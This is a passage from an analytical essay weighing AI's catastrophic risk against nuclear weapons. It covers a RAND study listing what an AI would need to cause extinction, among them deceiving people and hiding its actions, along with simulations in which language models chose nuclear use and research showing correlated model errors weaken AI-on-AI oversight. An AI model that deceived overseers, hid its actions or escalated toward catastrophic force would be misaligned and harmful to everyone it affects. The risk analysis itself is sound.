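A comparison of harm leaves out the lives a technology saves. Electricity kills people, but it also runs incubators, refrigerators and water pumps, and a country that gave it up to prevent electrocutions would lose far more lives than it saved. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the nuclear comparison draws attention to AI in weapons and away from what AI could do for prosperity and security. Narayanan and Kapoor add that AI's benefits won't arrive automatically, and that badly designed rules could delay them.

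Suppose an AI system for hospitals saves 100,000 lives a year but has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a failure that kills 10 million people. The expected harm is 10,000 deaths a year, so on average the system saves 90,000 more people than it kills. The lives saved should count in deciding whether to install the system, but not in measuring its worst case, because the failure would kill 10 million people regardless of how many the system had saved before. The decision also depends heavily on a probability that nobody can measure well. If the chance of failure is 1 in 50, the expected harm rises to 200,000 deaths a year, and on average the system kills more people than it saves.

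A fair comparison would have to count the benefits of both technologies. Supporters of nuclear weapons say that the fear of retaliation has prevented wars between great powers. Historians can't confirm this, because they can't observe how the Cold War would have gone without the weapons, but if it is true, deterrence could have saved millions of lives.

People also do not have to accept or reject AI as a whole. A hospital can use AI to read scans without letting it order drugs, and a government that wants AI to read scans does not need to put it in charge of missiles. For each use, the relevant benefit is how many more lives AI would save than the next best arrangement, which may be the same software with a person checking its work.

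## The case that AI's worst harm would come through other weapons

The third position accepts that most uses of AI do limited harm or none. People who hold it think AI could kill on a nuclear scale only through existing means of mass killing, by making them easier to get or making people more likely to use them. A government could put AI into every school, shop and tax office without adding to this danger, while one system that misread radar signals during a crisis could greatly increase it. If this is right, the worst case depends on AI's use in a few domains, chiefly nuclear weapons and biology, and the number of other uses hardly matters.

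This view comes naturally to people who have worked on nuclear weapons. A writer for the Federation of American Scientists who began in nuclear non-proliferation claims that AI has "supercharged the threat of nuclear weapons". The quotation gives no measure of how much AI has increased the threat.

### How a risk multiplier works

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, apply the idea to AI that already exists or is being built. They borrow the term "risk factor" from the philosopher Toby Ord. It means a situation that makes a catastrophe threatening humanity's long-term future more likely, or leaves people less able to respond to one, even if the situation poses no such threat itself. The usual example is a war between great powers, which might leave most people alive but push one side to use nuclear or biological weapons.

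They describe several such routes. Rivalry over AI could raise tension between nuclear states until one considered striking first. A state that used better hacking tools to learn its enemy's secrets could also be tempted to strike first. Malicious people could use AI to help design a pathogen. Recommendation algorithms on social media could spread falsehoods about vaccines and so worsen the public's response to a pandemic, whatever its origin. None of these routes requires an AI system as intelligent as a person.

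The last example counts against the claim that only a few domains matter. If Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen are right, an algorithm that chooses videos, which nobody would list as a dangerous military technology, could raise the death toll of an engineered disease.

Their diagram of causes and effects shows which routes might exist, but not how strong they are. They also deliberately leave out most of AI's benefits, some of which would reduce the same dangers. In a study for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) list three ways in which commercial technology could make nuclear weapons more dangerous, including new weaknesses in nuclear forces and new paths to their use. But they also list three opportunities, including more reliable warning of an attack, so the technology could reduce the nuclear danger overall.

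Suppose, for illustration, that without AI the chance of a nuclear war were 1 percent a year, and that such a war would kill 100 million people. The expected harm would be 1 million deaths a year. If AI raised the chance to 1.2 percent, the expected harm would rise to 1.2 million deaths a year. If AI also made the average war 50 percent deadlier, perhaps by leaving governments less time to stop after the first strikes, the total would rise to 1.8 million, because the two effects multiply. The same AI would cause none of these additional deaths in a world without nuclear weapons.

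### RAND's search for a route to extinction

In May 2025, RAND, an American research organisation that helped develop Cold War nuclear strategy, published a study of specific ways AI might cause human extinction. The lead author, Michael Vermeer, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and examined three threats that people often call existential.

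| Route | Could it kill everyone? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | The team found no plausible way | People are too many and too scattered, even for all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads |
| Engineered pathogens | The team could not rule it out | Some communities would isolate themselves, and AI would have to reach them |
| Powerful greenhouse gases | Yes, in principle | Factories would have to make a few hundred million tonnes without anyone stopping them |

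Human extinction is hard to cause because a small number of survivors is enough to prevent it. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species.

The team concluded that an AI system would need four things, and that its attempt would fail if it lacked any of them:

- the aim of causing extinction
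- control over key physical systems, such as missile launchers or chemical factories
- the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep going once no people were left to maintain it

Vermeer says none of the scenarios could happen by accident, but he finds it plausible that someone could build a system with all four capabilities, perhaps without meaning to.

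This study is not evidence that AI is less dangerous than nuclear weapons, though people could easily cite it that way. By the same test, nuclear weapons are not an extinction threat either. The team deliberately set aside global catastrophes and the collapse of society, so an AI-assisted plague that killed 5 billion people would not have counted. The study is more useful for its list of conditions, two of which depend on how widely people use AI. At present, a plague that killed the staff of power stations would soon stop the data centres too, but it might not if robots ran the power stations.

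The greenhouse gases also don't fit well with a position about weapons, because they come from ordinary industry. But RAND wrote in its report that it is unclear how AI would help produce them, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

RAND researchers also found that AI could not "at present" cause anyone to use nuclear weapons, because the systems for commanding them have strict safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk*. They added that this could change if a government put AI into the chain of decisions or if AI gained unauthorised access.

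A third way, The Sociable reports, is deception. It can be "soft", such as propaganda that convinces leaders their enemy is about to attack, or "hard", such as false sensor data. Codes and locks protect well against an intruder who tries to launch a missile, but much less well against a president with full authority who believes a false report. The finding about safeguards is therefore more convincing for unauthorised launch than for deception.

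### False alarms and shorter warnings

False reports have reached nuclear forces before, without AI. In 1983, a Soviet early-warning computer reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, correctly told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The system had mistaken sunlight on the tops of clouds for an attack (World Economic Forum, 2018). Petrov was suspicious partly because the computer showed only five missiles, too few for a first strike.

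AI could make such errors rarer by comparing signals from many satellites and radars. But developers have no recordings of real nuclear attacks, so they would have to train the system on simulations. It could then fail on the kind of odd event that fooled the Soviet computer. An officer who had seen the system be right every day for ten years might also be less willing than Petrov to overrule it.

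A guest commentary, AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), adds that officers and leaders may have less time to verify a strike and choose a response. They have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes. That could fall below ten because new hypersonic glide weapons steer around sensors and defences, so radar detects them later. The commentary attributes part of this to AI, which the weapons use to navigate and adjust their course. Leaders under such pressure tend to settle on the first idea proposed. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, American officials proposed many of their most dangerous options in the first few days and had time to drop them.

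### Hidden missiles and submarines

Nuclear deterrence depends on an attacker expecting that some of its enemy's weapons will survive to be used in retaliation. The surest way to protect those weapons is to hide them, on trucks that move around or in submarines. AI could weaken that protection by searching far more satellite and drone images than human analysts could.

The 2026 war between the United States and Iran is an example of AI's use in non-nuclear warfare. According to AI Frontiers, Iranian crews tried to fire hidden missiles and drones before American drones found and destroyed them. American and Israeli forces used AI to track hundreds of thousands of moving objects, and the Americans struck more than 10,000 targets in four weeks.

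Finding a nuclear missile on a truck is a similar problem, except that missing even a few could be fatal for the attacker. Submarines are even harder to find, because light and radar barely penetrate seawater. But a government that merely fears its enemy can find its weapons may put them on higher alert, give local commanders more authority or plan to fire earlier, and each of these makes a false alarm more dangerous.

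Fear of falling behind in AI could have a similar effect. The commentary notes that China deters the United States with about 600 warheads against 3,700, or 16 percent as many, but argues that leaders would not tolerate having 16 percent of a rival's AI, because they believe that whoever gets ahead may stay ahead permanently. They also find AI harder to measure than missiles, and governments have exaggerated even missile numbers. In the 1950s, many Americans believed in a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. Neither existed, but the commentary says that both contributed to the Cuban missile crisis.

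### False information in a crisis

AI also makes convincing lies easy to produce. According to AI Frontiers, fake images and videos have already misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers, and American and Pakistani leaders have reacted to AI-made images and spread them online. None of this is close to a launch order, since governments can check a claim using satellites, spies and phone lines to their rivals. But a fake might do its damage within minutes, before an intelligence service could expose it.

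Researchers at RAND have described six ways in which AI could cause a major war and concluded that it probably won't. Their conclusion is compatible with AI modestly raising the chance of war. If AI raised that chance by a tenth, for example, any particular war would still probably have other causes.

### Who decides to launch

The commentary's main claim, given in its title, is that AI will not start a nuclear war but might make people more likely to start one. Its author gives reasons why no government will let a machine decide to launch. An enemy could fool such a system by manipulating its inputs. Political leaders do not give away the most important decision of their lives, and in China the authority belongs to one man, the chairman of the Central Military Commission. Researchers examined more than 9,000 public requests by the Chinese armed forces for AI projects and found none for nuclear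 decisions. Armed forces also have little need for AI to make these decisions, because planners choose most nuclear targets in advance.

Governments have made some commitments too. Section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for 2025 calls for keeping a human "in the loop" for nuclear decisions. In late 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI should never have the authority to start a nuclear launch. Britain, France and the United States had made a similar statement in 2022. None of these commitments binds Russia, India or Pakistan, and a later government could break or repeal them.

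The prediction that leaders will never delegate is probably right for peacetime, but the Soviet Union's Perimeter system is a partial exception. It was built to retaliate even if an attack killed the country's leaders. As far as outsiders know, officers in a bunker still had to take the last step, but much of the rest was automatic. Its builders cared about keeping power, but they feared losing the ability to respond, and AI-guided weapons that cut the warning time could revive that fear. The evidence from Chinese requests is also limited, because a government would be unlikely to publicize its most secret projects.

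The commitments cover the launch decision but mostly not the advice that comes before it. A president with six minutes, one screen and an AI system's assessment that an attack is under way still counts as a human in the loop, but is in a similar position to the hospital doctor who approves two hundred drug orders in a shift. At a roundtable in February 2026, experts from government, industry and universities saw considerable room for policy to reduce risks from AI in nuclear command and communications, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). They also considered how AI tools might lower nuclear risk.

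### War games with language models

In a 2026 study by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, language models made the decisions in simulated international crises and resorted to nuclear weapons 95 percent of the time, according to AI Frontiers. The New York Post reported that AI was more willing than people to start a nuclear war.

The percentage measures how often the models used nuclear weapons, but it doesn't show whether they fired one or thousands, which is the difference between the lowest and highest benchmarks. A model that treats a simulated crisis as a game or a story may also behave differently from one that advises a real government, just as human players take risks in war games that they would not take in office. The result is therefore a poor estimate of how often AI would cause a nuclear war, but it is a good reason not to let a language model decide whether to use nuclear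 weapons.

The commentary dismisses such studies too quickly, on the grounds that they assume a leader would hand over the decision or follow a machine's advice against his own judgment. By its own account, leaders under pressure seize on the first options they hear, and armed forces are bringing civilian language models into their systems. If a staff officer used one of these models to draft the options, the first option the president heard could come from the model, and he might never know that.

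### The biological route

In September 2026, Bill Gates said on Ezra Klein's New York Times podcast that AI "makes nuclear weapons look like nothing", according to the blog seemorerocks (2026), in *Bill Gates*. Constantin (2026), in *The most dangerous thing*, reports that he also called AI "the most dangerous thing that humans have ever gone near" in the interview. In a calmer 2023 essay, quoted by Fortune (2023), he cited the control of nuclear weapons as an example of people managing a frightening technology.

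He argues mostly from biology and says little about breadth. Nuclear weapons need rare material, large factories and a lot of money, so only states have built them. Gates told Klein that designing a new pathogen also used to require a state, but that small groups can now do it with the latest AI tools. He said AI crossed this threshold, and another for cyberattacks, early in 2026.

On NBC's *Meet the Press* that month, Bill Gates said AI is "certainly powerful enough to drive events that cause a billion deaths", though he thought it would be hard to kill everyone. The Daily Beast's *Bill Gates Shares Chilling AI Prediction* quotes him as saying that "people with ill intent using the latest AI tools" are more powerful than any earlier weapon. This is close to calling AI a risk multiplier, because the danger lies in what people do with the tools.

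A billion deaths would be nearly three times the direct deaths in the famine study's all-out war, but only about a fifth of the total once famine is included. So even by his own figure, nuclear weapons would look like nothing only if we ignored nuclear winter. The figure is also a judgment, and designing a pathogen is only one step towards killing that many people. According to RAND, an attacker would also have to acquire materials, process them, turn the result into a weapon and spread it. Text from an AI helps less with some of these steps than with others.

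Hong and colleagues tested part of this in a randomized trial of 153 biology novices, some of whom had access to AI models from mid-2025. The groups did not differ significantly on the trial's main measure. This is evidence against the simplest version of the fear, that anyone with a chatbot can become a capable biologist. People can still fail at a procedure after a model has explained it to them correctly.

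But the trial doesn't refute Gates's claim. The models tested predate the threshold he describes, and his claim, as Constantin reports it, is about small groups, whose members might have laboratory training. A trial with 153 people can also miss a moderate effect, which matters if many people try. If AI raised an attacker's chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, a trial of this size wouldn't detect the change, but the expected harm of each attempt would double.

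In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had blocked a request for help with a proposal to make a mosquito-borne virus progressively more harmful, according to the Los Angeles Times. The company acknowledged that such research could also lead to better vaccines. Gates has complained that Anthropic's filters are too strict and also catch legitimate questions, sending people who ask about cancer to weaker models.

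The ambiguity limits what follows from the claim that only a few domains matter, because the danger may be confined to those domains even if the controls can't be. In an August interview in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026), Gates called for mandatory reviews of any AI system that someone could use to make new molecules and start a pandemic. That could include general-purpose models, which learn chemistry and biology along with everything else. By September, he wanted safeguards and monitoring in all AI models.

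### Counting the same deaths twice

If AI contributes to a nuclear war, people can reasonably blame the deaths on AI, on the weapons or on both. But a comparison of AI with nuclear weapons is flawed if it counts the same deaths in full for each.

Under the earlier invented numbers, the expected harm of nuclear war is 1 million deaths a year without AI and 1.2 million with it. This assumes, for simplicity, that AI makes war more likely but no deadlier.

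| Method | Deaths per year assigned to nuclear weapons | Deaths per year assigned to AI | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blame both in full for every war in which AI is involved | 1.2 million | 1.2 million | 2.4 million |
| Ask how many deaths would disappear without each | 1.2 million | 0.2 million | 1.4 million |
| Divide the deaths that need both equally | 1.1 million | 0.1 million | 1.2 million |

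The top row covers the likely case in which armed forces use AI in every future war. In that row, AI's harm equals that of nuclear weapons, and would do so even if AI had no effect on the chance of war. Adding the two harms together also counts each death twice.

The middle row is more useful because it shows how much difference each technology makes. Removing nuclear weapons would prevent all 1.2 million deaths, and removing AI would prevent 200,000. The sum is still too high because those 200,000 deaths require both AI and nuclear weapons, so removing either would prevent them. This matters only if someone adds the two figures. The bottom row gives the right total, but its equal split is only a convention.

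By the middle method, AI would have to double the chance of nuclear war to add as many deaths as nuclear weapons would cause without it. None of the evidence about early warning, hidden missiles or fake videos measures how much AI changes that chance, so nobody can say whether the true multiplier is 2, 1.1 or below 1.

Comparisons of worst cases have the same problem, though it is harder to notice. If AI could start an all-out nuclear war, its worst case is at least as bad as that of nuclear weapons, but the same is true of a faulty radar or a reckless president. AI Frontiers notes that the belief that railways and fast-firing artillery favoured the attacker helped drive governments into the First World War. Historians may call that belief a cause of the war without concluding that railways are as deadly as a world war.

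The biological route is different because the nuclear total does not include people who die in an engineered pandemic. The comparison should still leave out pandemics that attackers would have caused without AI. But the harm AI adds beyond those could reach the scale of a regional or even an all-out nuclear war.

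## Whether harm grows with the number of systems AI runs

If AI could cause nuclear-scale harm only through other weapons, the number of hospitals and banks that use it would hardly matter. People who argue that broad deployment makes AI comparably dangerous think this number matters a great deal. Simple arithmetic shows what the disagreement depends on.

Suppose 1,000 organisations each let an AI system run something that can kill people, such as a hospital pharmacy or a railway junction. The numbers in this example are invented. Each system has a 1 percent chance per year of a serious failure, and each failure kills 10 people. On average, 10 systems fail and 100 people die every year.

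If the failures are independent, meaning that one failure doesn't make another more likely, the number of deaths stays close to that average. In most years, between 4 and 16 systems fail. The chance of more than 30 failures in a year, which would kill over 300 people, is under one in ten million. With more systems, the total would vary even less relative to its size. If there were 100,000, about 1,000 would fail each year, and the number would rarely be more than 10 percent above or below that.

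The 100,000 systems would still kill about 10,000 people a year, so the deaths would reach the lowest nuclear benchmark in ten years. But people would die in thousands of separate accidents, as they do on the roads, and engineers could learn from each one.

### One cause shared by all

Reactor safety analysts use the beta-factor model to estimate the danger of a common-cause failure, such as a fire that disables both a pump and its backup. Engineers in other industries have since adapted it. ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* explains that the model divides each component's failure rate into a share called beta, which comes from causes common to the whole group, and a remainder from causes that affect only that component. According to PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, the main simplification is the assumption that every component in the group fails whenever the common cause occurs.

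Suppose beta is one tenth for the 1,000 AI systems. Of each system's 1 percent risk, 0.9 percent comes from its own faults and 0.1 percent from a fault they all share, such as a bad update from one supplier. The separate failures kill 90 people a year on average. The shared failure kills 10,000 people once in 1,000 years on average, which adds 10 deaths a year. Expected deaths are still 100 a year, but there is now a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of 10,000 deaths.

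The table shows the same systems with other values of beta. Expected deaths are 100 a year in every row.

| Beta | Average deaths a year from separate failures | Yearly chance that all 1,000 systems fail together | Deaths if they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | Practically none | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 90 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 1 in 200 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |

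Beta changes how likely the disaster is but not its size, which is the number of systems that fail multiplied by the deaths each failure causes. Broader deployment therefore raises the average harm, while shared causes of failure create the tail of extreme outcomes. How large those outcomes are depends on how severe a failure is in each domain.

Experience would be a poor guide to the risk of a rare shared failure, as with the dam above the capital. If beta is one tenth, there is a 98 percent chance that 20 years will pass without one.

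Ten thousand deaths is a tenth of the benchmark for one destroyed city, and a billion deaths is 100,000 times more. Reaching a billion could take 100 million systems that each kill 10 people, or 1,000 that each kill a million. To kill a million people by failing, a system would have to control something like a whole country's electricity or food supply. There are few such systems, so whether people hand them over to AI matters far more than the total number of AI systems.

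A shared fault usually reaches only part of a group. If the bad update went to one system in ten, it would kill 1,000 people. Engineers have more elaborate models for such cases. Nobody has the failure records needed to estimate beta for AI systems, so the value of one tenth is only an illustration.

### Failures that cause other failures

Systems can also fail in a cascade, where one failure causes others. If each failure causes R more on average, those cause R² more, and so on. Counting the initial failure, the total is 1 + R + R² + …, which equals 1/(1 − R) as long as R is below 1. The table applies this formula to the 1,000 systems, with 10 initial failures a year and no shared cause.

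| R | Average failures per initial failure | Average deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 200 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 10,000 |

When R is close to 1, a small change in R has a large effect on expected deaths. An analyst who could not tell an R of 0.9 from an R of 0.99 would not know whether to expect 1,000 deaths a year or 10,000. If R is 1 or more, the formula no longer applies, because a cascade can keep growing until no systems are left to affect or somebody cuts the connections.

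Cascades also vary widely in size around these averages. If R is 0.9 and the number of further failures varies at random, about 40 percent of initial failures cause no others, while fewer than 2 percent grow into cascades of more than 100. An operator might see dozens of failures that stay small before one that spreads widely.

The formula assumes an endless supply of systems, so at an R of 0.99 it predicts 1,000 failures a year among 1,000 systems. It keeps R constant, although R may rise as spare capacity runs out and fall once operators disconnect the systems that still work. It ignores repairs. It also assumes that every failure kills the same number of people, but more patients will probably die at one hospital that loses its power, telephones and pharmacy on the same day than at three hospitals that each lose one of them.

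Breadth raises R only if the new systems depend on one another. Suppose a hospital's AI agent orders drugs directly from a wholesaler's AI agent, and an order is a hundred times too large. The pharmacist who used to phone in orders might have noticed the error, as might the person who answered. Without them, the mistake passes straight to the wholesaler's agent as an instruction.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

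A field planted with a single variety of wheat is a monoculture, and one disease can destroy all of it. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) applied this idea to algorithms. They showed that when many employers use the same algorithm to rank job applicants, for example, the employers themselves can end up worse off. Using different models would help only if they made different mistakes.

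*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this with more than 350 language models. It compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions from two public rankings, counting only the questions that both models got wrong. In one ranking, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, the two models chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected from random choice. In the other, with 349 models and about 12,000 questions, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design were more alike. But one model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 percent of the questions they both missed, so a hospital that used one to check the other would have caught almost none of those errors. The researchers knew of no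 public statement linking the two models.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which twenty firms with the same job description each picked a language model at random, used it to rank real résumés and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 percent of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3 percent if the firms had ranked people at random. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so the models' agreement in rejecting them was not all error.

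Two members of the team had argued earlier that monoculture can be good for applicants on average, because firms still hire about as many people and the applicants whom every firm wants can choose where to work. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on how much welfare a hiring market can lose and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk in such markets. These arguments are reasonable for hiring, where a job that one person loses goes to someone else. They don't carry over to hospitals, because nobody gains if every hospital gives the same wrong dose.

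Better models seem to be more alike in their mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that pairs of accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models. They divided the models into five groups by accuracy, compared each model with those from other developers in its group, and corrected for agreement expected by chance.

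Better models can still fail together less often, because they make fewer errors overall. Suppose two models each get 20 percent of questions wrong and share half of those errors, so they fail together on 10 percent. If their successors get 4 percent wrong and share three quarters of the errors, they fail together on only 3 percent. The remaining errors may be more dangerous, though, if people have stopped checking. Goel and colleagues worry that people will rely on AI to find mistakes too subtle for humans to notice. In their tests, language models marking other models' answers gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

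*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means a perfect match, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically found among human forecasters. Removing questions whose answers the models might have seen in training made almost no difference. A government that consulted all three models would therefore tend to get errors in the same direction.

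In a test of Colombian law, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average (*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026)). For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent, less than the best single model's 90.5 percent. Both shared errors and the votes of weaker models lowered the majority's score.

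Choosing models that differ more could somewhat reduce the failures they share. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected answers by 38 models to 100 open-ended questions. They measured how alike the models were by compressing pairs of answers together, because texts with common patterns take up less space. On ten other tests, shared failure, corrected for chance, was about 48 percent lower among the least similar pairs than among the most similar, but still above the level expected by chance. The study did not test whether a group of dissimilar models would be more reliable in practice.

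These studies show that two models often make the same mistake on the same question, but none of them measures beta. A hospital and a bank ask different questions at different times, so a shared weakness might cause failures in them a year apart, or in only one of them. It would cause simultaneous failures if the same unusual input reached many systems at once, or if an attacker who had found the weakness used it everywhere on the same day. Beta is therefore probably higher for attacks than for accidents.

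### Shared suppliers

The number of available models overstates their variety. One public ranking lists more than 2,000, but many are variants of a few underlying designs, and Kim and colleagues link shared designs to shared errors. Different AI products can also depend on the same computers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than 62 percent of the cloud computing market, in which customers rent computers over the internet, according to IBTimes Australia's *Billions Lost to Server Outages in 2025*. A fault at one of these companies can disable services that use unrelated AI models.

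However, market share measures reach rather than breadth, so it doesn't show how many vital services would stop. Two recent failures give a better idea of what happens when a widely used supplier has a fault.

### CrowdStrike, July 2024

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). That was less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, but many of CrowdStrike's customers ran critical services.

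The insurer Parametrix estimated that the CrowdStrike outage disrupted one in four of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, and cost them $5.4 billion in total. The affected companies included every airline on the list and about 75 percent of the leading health care organisations and banks, according to Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024). Parametrix's chief executive said the worldwide cost could reach $15 billion, according to Neowin's *systems paralyzed by crowdstrike within 78 minutes to cause 15 billion*.

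Hospitals postponed surgery, including an open-heart operation in Kentucky. Ambulances in Dallas could not automatically alert emergency rooms, and at one point operators in New Hampshire could see emergency calls but not answer them. Bangkok Post's *Hospitals around the world hobbled by massive tech outage*, which describes these cases, mentions no deaths. The outage may have caused some that nobody attributed to it, because when a patient dies after a postponed operation, the illness appears to be the cause.

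The crashes would have had to cause one death for every 85 machines to match the 100,000 deaths of the lowest nuclear benchmark, and about three deaths per machine to match the 27 million direct deaths in the smallest regional war in the famine study. Most computers, even in airlines and hospitals, could not cause that many deaths by crashing.

### Microsoft, November 2026

On 12 November 2026, most users of Microsoft's online email service lost access to their mailboxes for almost 24 hours. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* attributes the outage to a defect in a software fix that Microsoft began installing in July on the servers that direct its network traffic. Microsoft introduced the fix gradually over several weeks, and nothing went wrong for more than three months. Its tests missed the defect because they used less powerful machines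 and different patterns of traffic.

The outage combined a common-cause failure with a cascade. Every server that had received the fix had the same defect, which stayed dormant until the load became heavy. About 15 hours before the outage, Microsoft's systems moved chat and meeting traffic from Teams onto the servers that handled email. Nearly 14 percent of capacity was already offline because of an unrelated problem. When American traffic peaked, servers began to fail, and the system sent their work to the remaining ones, which then failed too. At the worst point, more than 80 percent of the servers in North America stopped responding, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026). Barriers meant to confine such a failure to one group of servers also failed, so it spread around the world.

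Moving the Teams traffic was itself a routine safety measure. Microsoft has two sets of these servers, which it described as "independent and heterogeneous", so that services can switch when one has trouble (ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026)). The switch added load to the servers with the hidden defect, which shows that a backup meant to protect against one failure can help cause another.

The outage disrupted government offices in Japan, police forces in Britain, courts in the Philippines and airlines' email in India. One financial company in Taiwan confirmed trades by fax, according to *Microsoft restores service to Outlook and Teams after global outage* (2026), which also gives an estimate of $300 million to $500 million for insured losses. The total cost was probably much higher, as IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) cites an estimate of about $7 billion.

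Accounts of the harm to patients conflict, though none of those cited here mentions a death. IBTimes Australia reports that the British health service cancelled some operations and that the outage disrupted urgent cancer referrals. The British minister for online safety, Ian Murray, told Parliament that he was not aware of any delays or of any patients in danger, but an opposition politician said at least 47 of the health service's regional organisations had reported difficulties (Quinn, in *Worldwide Microsoft outage did not put NHS patients at risk, minister claims*). The minister had a reason to play the problem down, but he also admitted that a longer outage could have been more serious. Arab News' *England's health service triggers contingency after Microsoft outage* reports that staff used paper records and that a union leader called the impact serious but said life-threatening emergency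 call-outs appeared unaffected.

Neither CrowdStrike's failure nor Microsoft's was an AI failure, and Microsoft ruled out AI as the cause. But AI suppliers also send updates to many customers at once, and their products depend on other companies' services. During the Microsoft outage, the tools that connect OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to Microsoft email both returned errors, so a company that had bought both as a precaution would have lost both connections.

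The two outages are good evidence that one fault can reach many sectors within hours. They are also evidence that such a fault need not kill many people, as long as the systems that fail mostly handle information and staff can use telephones, paper or fax instead. Staff would have had fewer alternatives if the systems had been running ventilators or power stations without approval, or if the telephones had failed too.

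### A cluster of failures

The Microsoft outage was one of several disruptions within four weeks. A power problem in London had disrupted Google's cloud and British banking apps on 20 October. On 13 November, a router replacement led to the longest nationwide halt to American flights in 25 years, and three days later a hardware fault slowed payments at the bank JPMorgan Chase. Sanders cited disruptions like these in his December speech. CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026) concludes that the failures were separate and fell close together by chance, though shared dependence on a few suppliers made them more harmful.

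The outage counts support that reading. Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026) cites a tracker that counted 18 major outages at four cloud companies between January and 10 November. At that rate, about half of all four-week periods would contain two or more by chance alone, so a Google outage and a Microsoft outage in the same month need not share a cause. The rate itself may still be a worry, because the same tracker had counted only 44 outages in the previous six years, about seven a year. Either major outages have become more common or the tracker now catches more of them.

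### What keeps failures apart

The strongest reason to expect a low beta is that organisations use the same model in different ways. Suppose a hospital and a translation agency both use a model that misreads decimal points. The hospital's software might reject any dose above a fixed limit, a nurse might notice a strange order, and the agency might never handle a number that matters. Breadth includes this variety of uses, and the different instructions, tools and human checks that come with it can make simultaneous failure less likely.

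There is little direct evidence of how well this works for AI. Tieman and Markou tested models without tools or memory, and expect that adding them could make systems more different or more alike. Systems would become more alike if, for example, thousands of companies copied the same recommended instructions or connected their agents to the same database. Human checks also weaken when people approve orders without reading them.

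Some evidence from outside AI suggests that separating systems helps. Organisations that ran Microsoft's email on their own servers were partly spared in November. Microsoft now plans to divide its network into smaller zones to limit how far a failure can spread, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026). In the cascade model, that would lower R without reducing the number of users. Engineers and buyers can partly choose how much failure is shared, although separation costs money and its benefits are invisible in years when nothing goes wrong.

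AI can also protect many systems at once. An AI system that finds a security flaw can help repair it for every customer, just as an attacker could exploit it against every customer. Narayanan and Kapoor are hopeful about defence partly because tools that find flaws have mainly helped defenders so far. But security software installed on many systems also gives them a new way to fail together, as happened to CrowdStrike's customers.

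Suppose the 1,000 systems, with a beta of one tenth, all install an AI defender that prevents nine out of ten failures of either kind. Expected deaths fall from 100 a year to 10. Suppose also that the defender has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a faulty update that makes every system fail. That adds 10 expected deaths a year, for a total of 20, which is still four fifths fewer than without the defender. But the yearly chance of 10,000 deaths rises slightly, from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 900. Installing the defender everywhere is therefore the best choice for a buyer who looks only at the average, but a buyer who cares most about the worst case might want several different defenders and would have to check that they don't share a flaw.

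## How much control AI systems have today

If many AI systems fail in the same way, the damage depends on what they control and whether anyone checks what they do. The usual adoption figures don't measure either of these.

OpenAI reported in February 2026 that more than 900 million people use its chatbot ChatGPT each week. The share of American firms that tell the US Census Bureau they use AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis (2026) in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*. McKinsey (2026) found in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40 percent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier.

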